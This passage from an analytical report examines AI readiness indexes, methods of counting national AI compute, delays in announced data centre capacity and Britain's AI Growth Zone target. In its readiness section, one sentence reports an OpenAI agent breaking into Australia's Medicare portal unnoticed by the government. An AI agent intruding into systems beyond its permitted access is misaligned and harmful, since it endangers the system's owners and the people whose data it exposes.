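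With this measure, the result reversed. Countries with higher scores had lower mortality ratios, even after adjusting for income (regression coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). Mortality was most strongly linked to the "risk environment" part of the index, which covers matters such as political stability and public trust in government, rather than to the parts about laboratories or emergency plans.

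This is better evidence than the early studies because it deals with their two biggest problems, but it is not conclusive. The excess death estimates came from a single research institute's model. When the team repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the link did not reappear. Several of the researchers had helped produce the index. The evidence suggests that the index probably had some predictive value on average, but was a poor guide to particular countries, including the two at the top.

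### What carries over to AI

*Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources* (Nuzzo, Bell and Cameron, 2020), written by makers of the health index, argued that the United States had strong capabilities but failed to use them well. This is probably true, and it applies equally to AI, since a government could have an excellent safety institute and ignore its warnings. But the explanation also makes an index hard to prove wrong, because its makers can blame any failure on political leaders. An index that claims to measure readiness should try to include the ability to make decisions quickly and the public's willingness to follow them.

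The choice of outcome matters at least as much as the choice of index. Judging countries by reported AI incidents would repeat the mistake of the early COVID-19 studies, because countries that look harder for incidents find more of them. Researchers do not yet have a measure for AI, comparable to excess deaths, that would let them estimate unreported harm.

Other parts of the precedent do not apply to AI. COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, which gave researchers nearly 200 simultaneous tests of the same kind. No AI failure has provided a comparable set of tests. Serious AI failures may also begin with a handful of companies in a few countries, so a country's safety could depend mainly on decisions made abroad. Health officials in 2019 had over a century of experience with quarantine, vaccination and laboratory testing, whereas the first national AI safety institutes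 date only from November 2023. The items in an AI index are therefore more speculative than those in the health index, which is a reason to expect them to predict less.

Some indexes cover few countries, which would make a test even harder. With 40 countries, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a link only if the correlation between scores and outcomes were about 0.43 or stronger. With 195 countries, they would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2.

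The one relevant national case so far does not support the scores. Australia has the fourth-highest resilience score in the Oxford index, but its government did not notice an OpenAI agent's break-in at its Medicare portal until the company reported it. A single case can't discredit an index, and other governments might have done no better. A fairer test would compare how quickly different governments noticed similar intrusions. OpenAI's notices to affected organisations may already contain some of the necessary data, but the company has not published them by country.

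## How is a country's AI compute counted?

Several readiness indexes give countries points for computing infrastructure, but the OECD found in its 2023 blueprint that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. The OECD advised governments to ask how much AI compute their country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries.

The blueprint divides a country's AI compute into three dimensions. Capacity covers the supply of AI compute and the demand for it, now and in the future. Effectiveness is how well a country can use its compute, which depends on skilled workers, laws, research and the cost of access. Resilience includes security, supply chains, control over the hardware and environmental sustainability. A country that doubled its stock of chips but ran them all from one overloaded power grid would gain capacity but probably lose resilience.

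Almost all existing counts measure only capacity, and even that is hard to define. A government has to decide whether to include a foreign company's data centre on its own soil, or machines abroad that its researchers rent. It also has to separate AI from other computing. The OECD cites a Google study in which machine learning accounted for less than 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021. Counting all of Google's computing as AI compute would have overstated the total more than sixfold. The share is probably much higher now, but few companies publish this figure.

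The expert group behind the blueprint had co-chairs from Nvidia, Anthropic and the British government. Nvidia profits when governments decide they need more chips, so the blueprint's claim that having enough compute is critical to a country's economy deserves less trust than its advice on how to count compute.

### Counting cloud regions

The cheapest method is to look at what cloud companies offer customers. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues developed it for the OECD in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. Researchers check the public websites and ordering pages of nine large cloud companies, which together receive more than 70% of global spending on public cloud computing. They list each company's cloud regions, note which AI chips customers can rent there, and group the regions by country.

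According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a smaller pilot in 2023 covered six companies and found 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips capable of training advanced models, four more had chips suited only to running finished ones, and the other 21 had neither. Those 21 may still have had AI compute, since the pilot did not cover government supercomputers, companies' private clusters or smaller cloud providers.

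The OECD has since automated the search. Its software uses each company's API, an interface through which programs request information, to list the availability zones and the machines offered in each. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers. In the table below, fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose.

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
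| 1 | Train, fine-tune and run models | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Google TPU v7; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | Fine-tune and run models | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Run models | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | None of these | Nvidia Tesla P4 and P40 |

The tiers are broad. The top one includes both the A100 and the B300, which does roughly eight times as many 8-bit operations per second. The cut-offs also depend on the date. The OECD now considers the V100 unsuitable for training, but from 2019 to 2021 that chip supplied more than 90% of the performance of the machines recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Google's TPU v3 appears in both of the top two tiers, presumably by mistake.

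The main error comes from ignoring size, since the OECD can report only the share of each country's zones in each tier. A country whose only zone is top-tier scores 100%, while one with 40 top-tier zones out of 80 scores 50%, even though it probably has far more AI compute.

The automated version also leaves out Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, which the OECD plans to add. These are large omissions. For example, Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's estimates, lists about 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips at CoreWeave's site in Norway, equivalent to about 51,000 H100s.

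Counting regions works better for the narrower question of whether a business or university can rent a training chip inside a country. The answer is useful to organisations whose data cannot legally leave the country and to governments that want their own laws to apply to the hardware. Anyone with a customer account can check the answer.

### Lists of supercomputers

The Top500, which began in 1993, ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a set of linear equations. The OECD used the November 2022 list to compare countries in two ways:

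| Country | Share of machines | Share of total performance |
|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | 11% |
| United States | 25% | 44% |
| Japan | 6% | 13% |

China ranked first by number of machines but third by total performance. The average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one.

Adding up the performance of a country's supercomputers can overstate what they can do together, because ten small ones usually cannot work on one task as a single large one can. How much this matters depends on what the country wants to use them for. Training a leading model takes a very large machine, but several small ones may suit students and university researchers better. Thailand and Indonesia have taken the second approach, and their governments support clusters in universities.

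The Top500 is a poor guide to AI compute. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and many of the companies with the largest AI clusters do not. The test used for the ranking also runs in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI training needs, so it understates the AI performance of chips designed for that work.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They included a machine if it contained AI chips, was on a single campus, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it started running. They searched company announcements, the Top500 and a database of notable AI models, then looked up each machine's chips, owner, location and starting date. They based their country shares on 470 machines.

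In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance and China about 15%. In H100-equivalents, the totals were 850,000 for the United States, 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union.

The size of the American lead depends on the unit. The American total was about five times China's in 16-bit operations per second and nearly eight times China's in H100-equivalents. For the second measure, Pilz and colleagues rated each chip at the lowest precision it supports. This almost doubled the American figure but raised the Chinese one by only about 15%, probably because many of the Chinese chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers. The paper's text describes the lead as almost ninefold, which does not match its totals.

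A bigger problem is that the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and its coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's AI supercomputer performance and none of Apple's. Governments also publish more about their machines than companies do, which probably inflates the shares of countries where public institutions own most of the supercomputers. If coverage were equal everywhere, the country shares would be right, and China's true total would have been between 550,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

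Because the dataset misses so many machines, finding one more can substantially change a country's total. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, made up nearly a quarter of the American figure. China's share seemed to rise from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 before falling to 15%, and the researchers could not tell whether the rise was real. They were more confident about the overall distribution because they had checked it against other data. The gap between the United States and China is so large that it is probably real, but the dataset cannot reliably rank two countries with medium-sized totals.

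### Satellite images, permits and power equipment

Satellite images can reveal data centres whose owners publish very little. Epoch AI's database of AI data centres combines these images with building permits, company statements and occasionally drone footage. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate a data centre's computing power from a picture of its roof.

The researchers begin with news reports and company announcements, then search images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. These clues are less reliable in some countries, such as China, where substations are often indoors.

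The analysts then estimate power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. The formula is

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

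At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Other sites have been harder to estimate. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not work on them. Epoch AI now estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts for a site it puts at 100 megawatts.

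Using several sources narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power for each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

The analysts also have to judge whether a building is running. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, they looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers, and the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they concluded that one building was not yet operating at full capacity, because they saw no vapour and a crane still stood over it. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, snow in the fan openings suggested that some of the chillers were off. Such clues help distinguish operational capacity from stated capacity, but they reveal little about how heavily the chips are used.

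Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who later helped compile the supercomputer dataset, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use because they cannot show the chips inside a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and so had a stake in the argument, but the Omaha result supports her on power. Heim and Pilz's objection is stronger for chips, because analysts usually have to infer which ones a data center contains from its owner and opening date.

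The database started with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Adding up the entries for one country can still give a misleading total. Many local governments outside the United States do not put permits online, and the analysts can easily miss sites smaller than 100 megawatts. A country that relies on many small data centres will therefore appear to have less compute than it does. Epoch AI partly compensates by including smaller sites abroad than in the United States, but this makes US totals follow different rules from those of other countries.

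### Official inventories and company disclosures

A government could avoid much of this guesswork by asking owners what compute they have, but some owners may not know. When the OECD surveyed people familiar with AI compute in 2022, only 27% of the 118 respondents said they measured their capacity. Another 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it, and the rest did not know.

China publishes official counts. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres in 2023. A national project aimed to raise computing capacity to 300 exaFLOP per second (300 billion billion operations per second) at 32-bit precision by 2025.

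That target is hard to convert into chips. An H100 does about 67 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second, so the target equals roughly 4.5 million H100s. Mistakenly using the H100's 8-bit speed would give only 150,000, a thirtyfold difference. The target also covered national computing capacity in general, so even a correct conversion would not give the number of AI chips.

Company disclosures can be more precise, but they usually report information by company, not by country. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales draw on financial reports that do not give the location of every chip. The estimates still help identify which chips are at a particular site. If Epoch AI knows who owns the chips but not their type, it looks at what the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025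 contains Nvidia B200s.

Disclosures are also easy to misread in ways that would double a count. Nvidia's data sheets normally give speeds that assume a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the calculations. Most AI work does not use it, so the real peak speed is half the listed figure. Each GB200 contains two B200 chips, but when people in the industry report 50,000 "GB200" chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s.

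Researchers can use local government records to count chips when satellite images aren't enough. xAI occupies part of a shared building in Atlanta, so nobody can work out its computing power from the cooling equipment outside. But a county development authority approved a $700 million investment in hardware for the site. Documents submitted to the authority listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s, according to Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*.

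### From megawatts to chips

Companies and governments often describe data centres in megawatts, which analysts then have to convert into computing power. Epoch AI uses this formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that the AI chips need. The analysts then convert the chips into H100-equivalents.

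The Atlanta site has 17.33 megawatts of IT power and 11,470 H100-equivalents in Globaia's copy of the data, figures that Epoch AI's own page rounds to 17 and 11,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The two sites therefore imply different conversion rates:

Atlanta: 11,470 ÷ 17.33 ≈ 662 per megawatt, or about 66,000 per 100 megawatts

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 476 per megawatt, or about 48,000 per 100 megawatts

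The rates differ because Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which do fewer operations for each watt of power. Neither rate is a measurement, however. Epoch AI seems to have calculated Atlanta's power from its chips. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw up to 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 6.5 kilowatts with A100s. Adding Epoch AI's standard 14% for other equipment gives

(11,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 + 1,448 ÷ 8 × 6.5) × 1.14 ≈ 17,330 kilowatts

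which matches the entry. The Atlanta rate therefore reflects Nvidia's specifications and not a reading from the building's electricity meter.

Other sites widen the range. The figures below come from Globaia's copy and from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database:

| Site | Main chip | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
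| Anthropic Lake Mariner | Google TPU v7 | 210 | 293,000 | 140,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 124,000 |
| xAI Atlanta | Nvidia H100 | 17.3 | 11,470 | 66,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 31,885 | 19,000 |

Lake Mariner gets more than seven times as much computing from each megawatt as Zhangbei. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export rules. It has fast memory, so it is probably better at running trained models than this comparison suggests. Even so, a country with 500 megawatts of H20s would have fewer H100-equivalents than a country with 100 megawatts of TPU v7s.

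Ranking data centers by power can give a different order than ranking them by computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts and Abilene at 824. But Abilene has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

Estimates for a single site can also change suddenly. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Horinger's compute from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, and its estimate of the site's power from 184 megawatts to 170. It had lowered its estimate of Ascend 910C chips there from 118,000 to 104,700 and added 7,700 of the older 910B chips.

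This 9% cut is small compared with the remaining uncertainty. If the estimate of Horinger's power is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have between 58,000 and 113,000 H100-equivalents. The compute estimate also assumes that about 76% of the server racks are occupied, a rate reported for the wider Horinger New Area, not Huawei's campus specifically. If every rack were full, the same method would give about 107,000. Even the highest of these figures is less than a tenth of the 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the database.

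Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus changed much more on the same day, falling from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, although its estimate of the site's power barely changed. Epoch AI had assumed that all the chips there were Ascend 910Cs, but now thinks that nearly half are H20s. Five days earlier, it had raised the site's total from 76,000 to 97,000. For Chinese sites in particular, misjudging the type of chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the power.

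Megawatt figures also differ in what they cover. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, total facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power. Average consumption is lower than either, typically 60–80% of capacity.

Data centres announced with the same power capacity can hold very different amounts of compute. A 100-megawatt AI data centre would hold about 140,000 H100-equivalents if the figure refers to IT power and the operator installs TPU v7s. It would hold about 34,000 if the figure includes a 40% overhead for cooling and other equipment and the operator installs the same mix of Ascend chips as at Horinger. Both estimates assume that the data centre opens on time and at full size.

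## How much announced data centre capacity gets built on time?

Many data centres open later than their developers announced, and some never open. In the most widely quoted estimate, 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. Other analysts called this estimate badly wrong, mainly because they disagreed about which projects to count.

### From announcement to working chip

A data centre project usually passes through eight stages, although some overlap and the order varies:

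| Stage | What the developer has done | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Bought, leased or reserved a site | Property records |
| Permits | Won approval to build and, if it will burn gas on site, to pollute the air | Local and state filings |
| Finance | Raised the money, often after signing a customer | Accounts and loan announcements |
| Grid connection | Signed an agreement with a utility or arranged its own generators | Utility and regulator filings |
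| Construction | Laid foundations and put up steel | Satellite images |
| Power | Switched on the electricity and cooling | Thermal images |
| Chips installed | Connected the servers | Mostly company statements |
| Chips in use | Started running customers' work | Very little |

The stages before construction take longest. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon take 5.3 years to develop a data centre, including 3 years before construction. Other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Construction therefore takes 2.3 years for the first group and 2.7 for the second, so most of the difference arises before construction starts. A developer that announces an opening date when it has only land must guess how long permits and negotiations will take.

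Published totals often combine projects at all these stages. Cleanview, a firm that tracks American data centres, identified about 90 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that developers planned to install at their sites. Only 2.2% of it was operating and 1.2% was under construction. Another 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% or so was at an earlier stage.

Counts of projects have the same problem. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) cites figures from the data company GlobalData showing that 526 of 583 projects announced worldwide in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData rated only 31 of those 526 as highly likely to reach it. Most were too new for the delay to be surprising, but 387 projects from 2024 and 149 from 2023 had not started construction either.

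### Sightline's estimate for 2026

The 30–50% estimate comes from Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy projects. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reported that Sightline was tracking 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts, announced since 2024, with 190 GW in total. About 140 of these projects, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. In February, about 5 GW was under construction, and Sightline could see no building work on the other 11 GW.

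The expected delays reduce the total as follows:

16 GW × (1 − 0.30) = 11.2 GW

16 GW × (1 − 0.50) = 8 GW

Sightline therefore expected 8 to 11.2 GW of the listed capacity to open on time. Even 8 GW would be a record, because the firm counted nearly 6 GW of openings in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

The range is hard to reconcile with Sightline's own construction figures. If all 5 GW under construction opened on time, another 3 to 6.2 GW would have to come from projects with no visible building work in late February. Wang gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and only ten months of the year remained. Taken literally, these figures imply that about 69% of the capacity (11 of 16 GW) would be late. The range could hold only if many developers built unusually fast or Sightline had missed some construction already under way.

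Wang based the range partly on the previous year, when 26% of expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects postponed their openings with little notice. Latitude Media (2026) instead describes the 26% as a share of 110 projects. The two shares could be quite different, because one very large site can have as much capacity as twenty ordinary ones.

Counting by calendar year also treats a data centre due in January 2026 as on time if it opens in November, but one due in December 2026 as late if it opens a month later. A Financial Times investigation instead looked for delays of more than three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, the investigation used satellite images analysed by SynMax and found about 40% of American AI sites due in 2026 at risk. The companies denied that they were behind schedule.

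### Global and American figures

Sightline's 16 GW figure is worldwide, as its press release (2026) makes clear, but some journalists applied it to the United States. Sims (2026) made this mistake in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, and also gave the capacity with no sign of progress as 16 GW instead of 11 GW.

Sightline counted about 12 GW planned to open in the United States in 2026, of which about 5 GW was under construction. That is 42% of the American total, compared with 31% of the global one. Both percentages use the same 5 GW because, according to Latitude Media, most of it was in the United States. If the figures are right, developers elsewhere planned to open about 4 GW that year and had started almost none of it, though Sightline may be worse at spotting construction abroad. Applying the 30–50% range to the American figure alone would leave 6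 to 8.4 GW.

In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) also reported Sightline's estimate as if it were new, attributing it to a firm called Currence. The figures were the same, with 777 projects, 190 GW, and 5 GW under construction, but readers who saw both stories could easily have thought they described separate studies.

### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing database, criticised the estimate in June. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argued that Sightline's list probably consists mainly of large, publicly announced projects. Such a list over-represents speculative projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be late. They calculated from satellite images that two large cloud companies alone had more than 5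 GW under construction, not counting buildings that other developers were putting up for them.

They also argued that most of the supposedly delayed capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Energy Abundance, for example, announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of work there. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned to open 50 megawatts of a 1,200-megawatt campus in Texas in 2026, but some public estimates listed the whole campus for that year, 24 times the capacity actually due.

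SemiAnalysis places such projects in 2028 or later. It treats a project as less risky once the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits. Its forecast for the data centres that the biggest cloud companies are building for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. Its forecast for space that other companies build and rent out changed by less than 5%.

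Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that some serious projects are late. At Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, developers first planned two groups of gas turbines, each just below the pollution threshold for a stricter permit. Regulators doubted the turbines would stay below it, so Oracle switched to fuel cells. These still need a gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. In June Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029.

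Epoch AI projected that this campus would be completed in 2028. Epoch's satellite image from 22 June showed structural work on the main buildings, none of which was operating yet. Trackers can correctly list the campus as under construction even though it has no fuel supply.

The rebuttal also has weaknesses. Knuhtsen and colleagues do not say whether the two companies' 5 GW was all due in 2026, as Sightline's was. If it included buildings due in 2027 or 2028, the two figures measure different things. They also wrote four months after Sightline, by which time developers had started many more buildings. A forecast that hardly changes can still be wrong, and outsiders cannot check this one because SemiAnalysis does not fully disclose its methods. SemiAnalysis also claims as a success its prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, but as of June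 the prediction matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

### Who was closer?

Sightline and SemiAnalysis agree more than their argument suggests. Both doubt that most of the 11 GW with no visible construction would open in 2026, and SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic about these projects, which it expects in 2028 or later. Sightline estimated how many announced projects would open on time, while SemiAnalysis estimated how much capacity would open, including capacity missing from Sightline's list.

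Sightline's list seems to have left out a lot. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) puts American additions in 2025 at about 11 GW, nearly twice what Sightline counted for the whole world. Sightline deliberately excludes small sites and anything announced before 2024, which explains part of the gap. The range of 8 to 11.2 GW is therefore not a forecast of all the capacity opening worldwide in 2026.

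Sightline's list of capacity due in 2026 also grew very late. In July 2025 the firm knew of only 8.9 GW due by the end of 2026, according to CTVC's *The data center report we promise you haven't read*. By February it had at least 16 GW for 2026 alone. Some of the increase came from wider coverage, as the database grew from 294 to 777 projects. The rest probably came from developers announcing projects with little more than a year to build them, which SemiAnalysis complained about.

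Other evidence supports the claim that newcomers are riskier. BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest American projects belong to companies that have never built a data centre. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* describes one such developer, Fermi, which planned a 17 GW campus in Texas and promised 1 GW of power by the end of 2026. Cleanview's satellite tracker showed that Fermi had not started its first building.

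Established developers can be late too. About a quarter of the nearly 5 GW that the developer QTS has announced since January 2024 was still under construction in early 2026, despite commitments to open it by the end of 2025. Analysts know this because QTS publishes the status of its projects. Amazon and Meta do not share their timelines, so their delays are harder to see. Companies that disclose more can therefore look worse, as also happens with AI incidents.

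The property company JLL reported in August that 66 GW was under construction in North America, according to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026). Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) gave a figure of 58 GW for the United States in November, based on satellite images. Two earlier counts differed widely. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) gave more than 47 GW worldwide, while Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* cited a figure of only 5.99 GW for the United States from CBRE, another property company.

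| Count | Date | Area | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE | End of 2025 | United States | 6 GW |
| MSCI | December 2025 | World | Over 47 GW |
| Sightline | February 2026 | World, projects due in 2026 only | About 5 GW |
| JLL | August 2026 | North America | 66 GW |
| Cleanview | November 2026 | United States | 58 GW |

CBRE's total is probably so low because it covers fewer markets and types of data centre. The other totals suggest that SemiAnalysis was right about the scale of the building boom. But they include buildings due in later years, so they do not show how much capacity opened on time.

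Openings are harder to count. Cleanview's *Data Centers in the United States* (2026) listed about 55 GW of operating capacity in July, and the firm reported 65 GW in November. If the whole increase were new capacity, American developers would have opened about 10 GW in four months, almost as much as in all of 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from data centres that Cleanview had previously missed.

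Sightline's estimate of the share of projects that slip has held up fairly well. SynMax reported that nearly 600 projects with over 30 GW had originally claimed a 2026 opening, but by April it considered only about 200 of them, with around 10 GW, likely to open that year. That shortfall of about two-thirds is worse than Sightline's range. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that slow construction will push nearly a third of the American capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. This estimate already gives little or no weight to speculative projects, so serious developers would account for most of the delay.

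SemiAnalysis was therefore probably more accurate about how much developers were building, and Sightline about how often announced dates slip. A firmer answer requires counting the data centres that opened in 2026.

One discount does not suit every project, because Rystad Energy expects a larger share of the capacity planned for earlier years to be built. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, and the firm expects 121 GW. It expects about 49 GW of the 191 GW planned for 2029 and 2030 (26%), which leaves roughly 72 GW of the 109 GW planned for 2027 and 2028 (66%). Projects with nearer dates have usually completed more of the eight stages.

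Even a finished building may not be running. The developer DataOne promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 at a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius. SemiAnalysis saw cooling equipment on the roof and concluded that about 25 megawatts of capacity had power by mid-December. But SynMax (2026) found that on 9 March neither of the first two buildings gave off the heat of a working data centre, although one looked complete. By late June that building was running at partial load and the other was still under construction, according to a later SynMax report (2026).

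### Why grid queues overstate demand

Some analysts use requests for grid connections to estimate future capacity. *Half of US data center pipeline is stalled* (Raman, 2026) reports that the queue of large electricity users in Texas reached about 474 GW in August 2026, and that data centres made up about 90% of it. The queue was more than five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW.

Most of the data centres in the queue to connect to the Texas grid will not be built soon, if ever. BloombergNEF estimates that the whole American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. At that rate, connecting the data centres in the Texas queue would take more than 40 years, even if no other state connected any.

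One reason for the excess is duplication. The American Public Power Association quotes Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, as saying that developers often pursue several projects while intending to build only one. If a company wants one 500-megawatt data centre but requests a connection in four places, the queues will show 2,000 megawatts of demand. If each site falls under a different grid operator, no operator will see all four requests in its own queue.

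Speculative applications further inflate the queue for grid connections. A connection can take 7 to 10 years in some cities, so a place in the queue is valuable even to a landowner with no customer and no money to build. In April, the Texas queue stood at about 410 GW, of which data centres accounted for roughly 357 GW. SemiAnalysis classified 311 GW of that data centre demand as "phantom", which would leave only about 46 GW of real demand. SemiAnalysis says speculative filings slowed after Texas began requiring a study fee and proof that applicants control their sites, but the queue still grew by about 64 GW between April and August.

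Signed agreements are better evidence than requests, but they may still overstate what developers will build. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026) reports the research firm Wood Mackenzie's estimate that large American electricity users had signed construction or supply agreements for 183 GW. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026) later put utilities' "high confidence" commitments at 303 GW. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 118 GW of data centres in total by 2030. Some of the agreements cover factories or years after 2030, but this probably does not explain the whole gap.

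BloombergNEF's forecast may be too low, since Cleanview's operating and under-construction totals already add up to 123 GW. But the two firms may define capacity differently, and some of the buildings under construction could open after 2030.

Queues can also miss real projects. Rystad Energy says about half of the capacity planned in Texas will be at data centres that generate their own power, and some of these will not connect to the grid. The Texas grid operator stopped approving new large data centre connections in August while it audited the requests, with a report due by 10 December 2026.

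## What happened when Britain counted promised data centres?

Britain has a national target for data centre capacity, and its government has often cited companies' announcements as signs of progress. In 2026, journalists, campaigners and members of parliament compared several of those announcements with what the companies had built. Britain is now probably the best-documented case of a country using announced capacity as a proxy for operational capacity.

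### A target of 6 gigawatts

In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* set a target of at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, more than three times what the country had at the time, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026).

*Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts Britain's capacity at about 2 GW in November 2026. It describes the 6 GW as the government's estimate of what the country will need, not a forecast of what companies will build. The 2 GW includes ordinary data centres, so if the target counts only AI-capable ones, the shortfall is more than about 4 GW. Even if all data centres count, developers would have to open about 1 GW a year until the end of 2030 to meet the target.

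### What a growth zone had to prove

The government's main tool is the AI Growth Zone, an area where data centres get priority for grid connections, help with planning permission and, in some regions, cheaper electricity. The formal application process opened on 30 April 2025. The law firm Slaughter and May set out what applicants had to show:

- Power: a grid connection of at least 500 megawatts, or a workable plan for one. The evidence was a letter from the National Energy System Operator, the public body that runs the electricity system, or from the local transmission company, confirming that it had allocated the capacity. Applicants could instead submit detailed plans to generate power on site.
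- Land: at least 100 acres ready for building by 2028, which the applicant owned or had a contract to acquire.
- Water: written confirmation from the local water company of how much it could supply, and a plan for waste water.
- Planning: permission to build, or a clear route to getting it by 2028.

A letter from the grid operator is harder to fake than a press release because the developer does not write it. But applicants could offer a planned connection and an expected permission instead of ones they had already secured. The criteria Slaughter and May lists also do not include a signed customer, financing or an order for chips, so a site could qualify before any company had decided to install computers there.

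The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology both promoted the zones and checked the applications. Its *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promised a Delivery Unit with two teams. One would find sites and investors and take them through assessment, and the other would make sure each zone was finished "to time and scope". The unit would also advertise the zones to companies worldwide, so it had a reason to want many zones and large figures.

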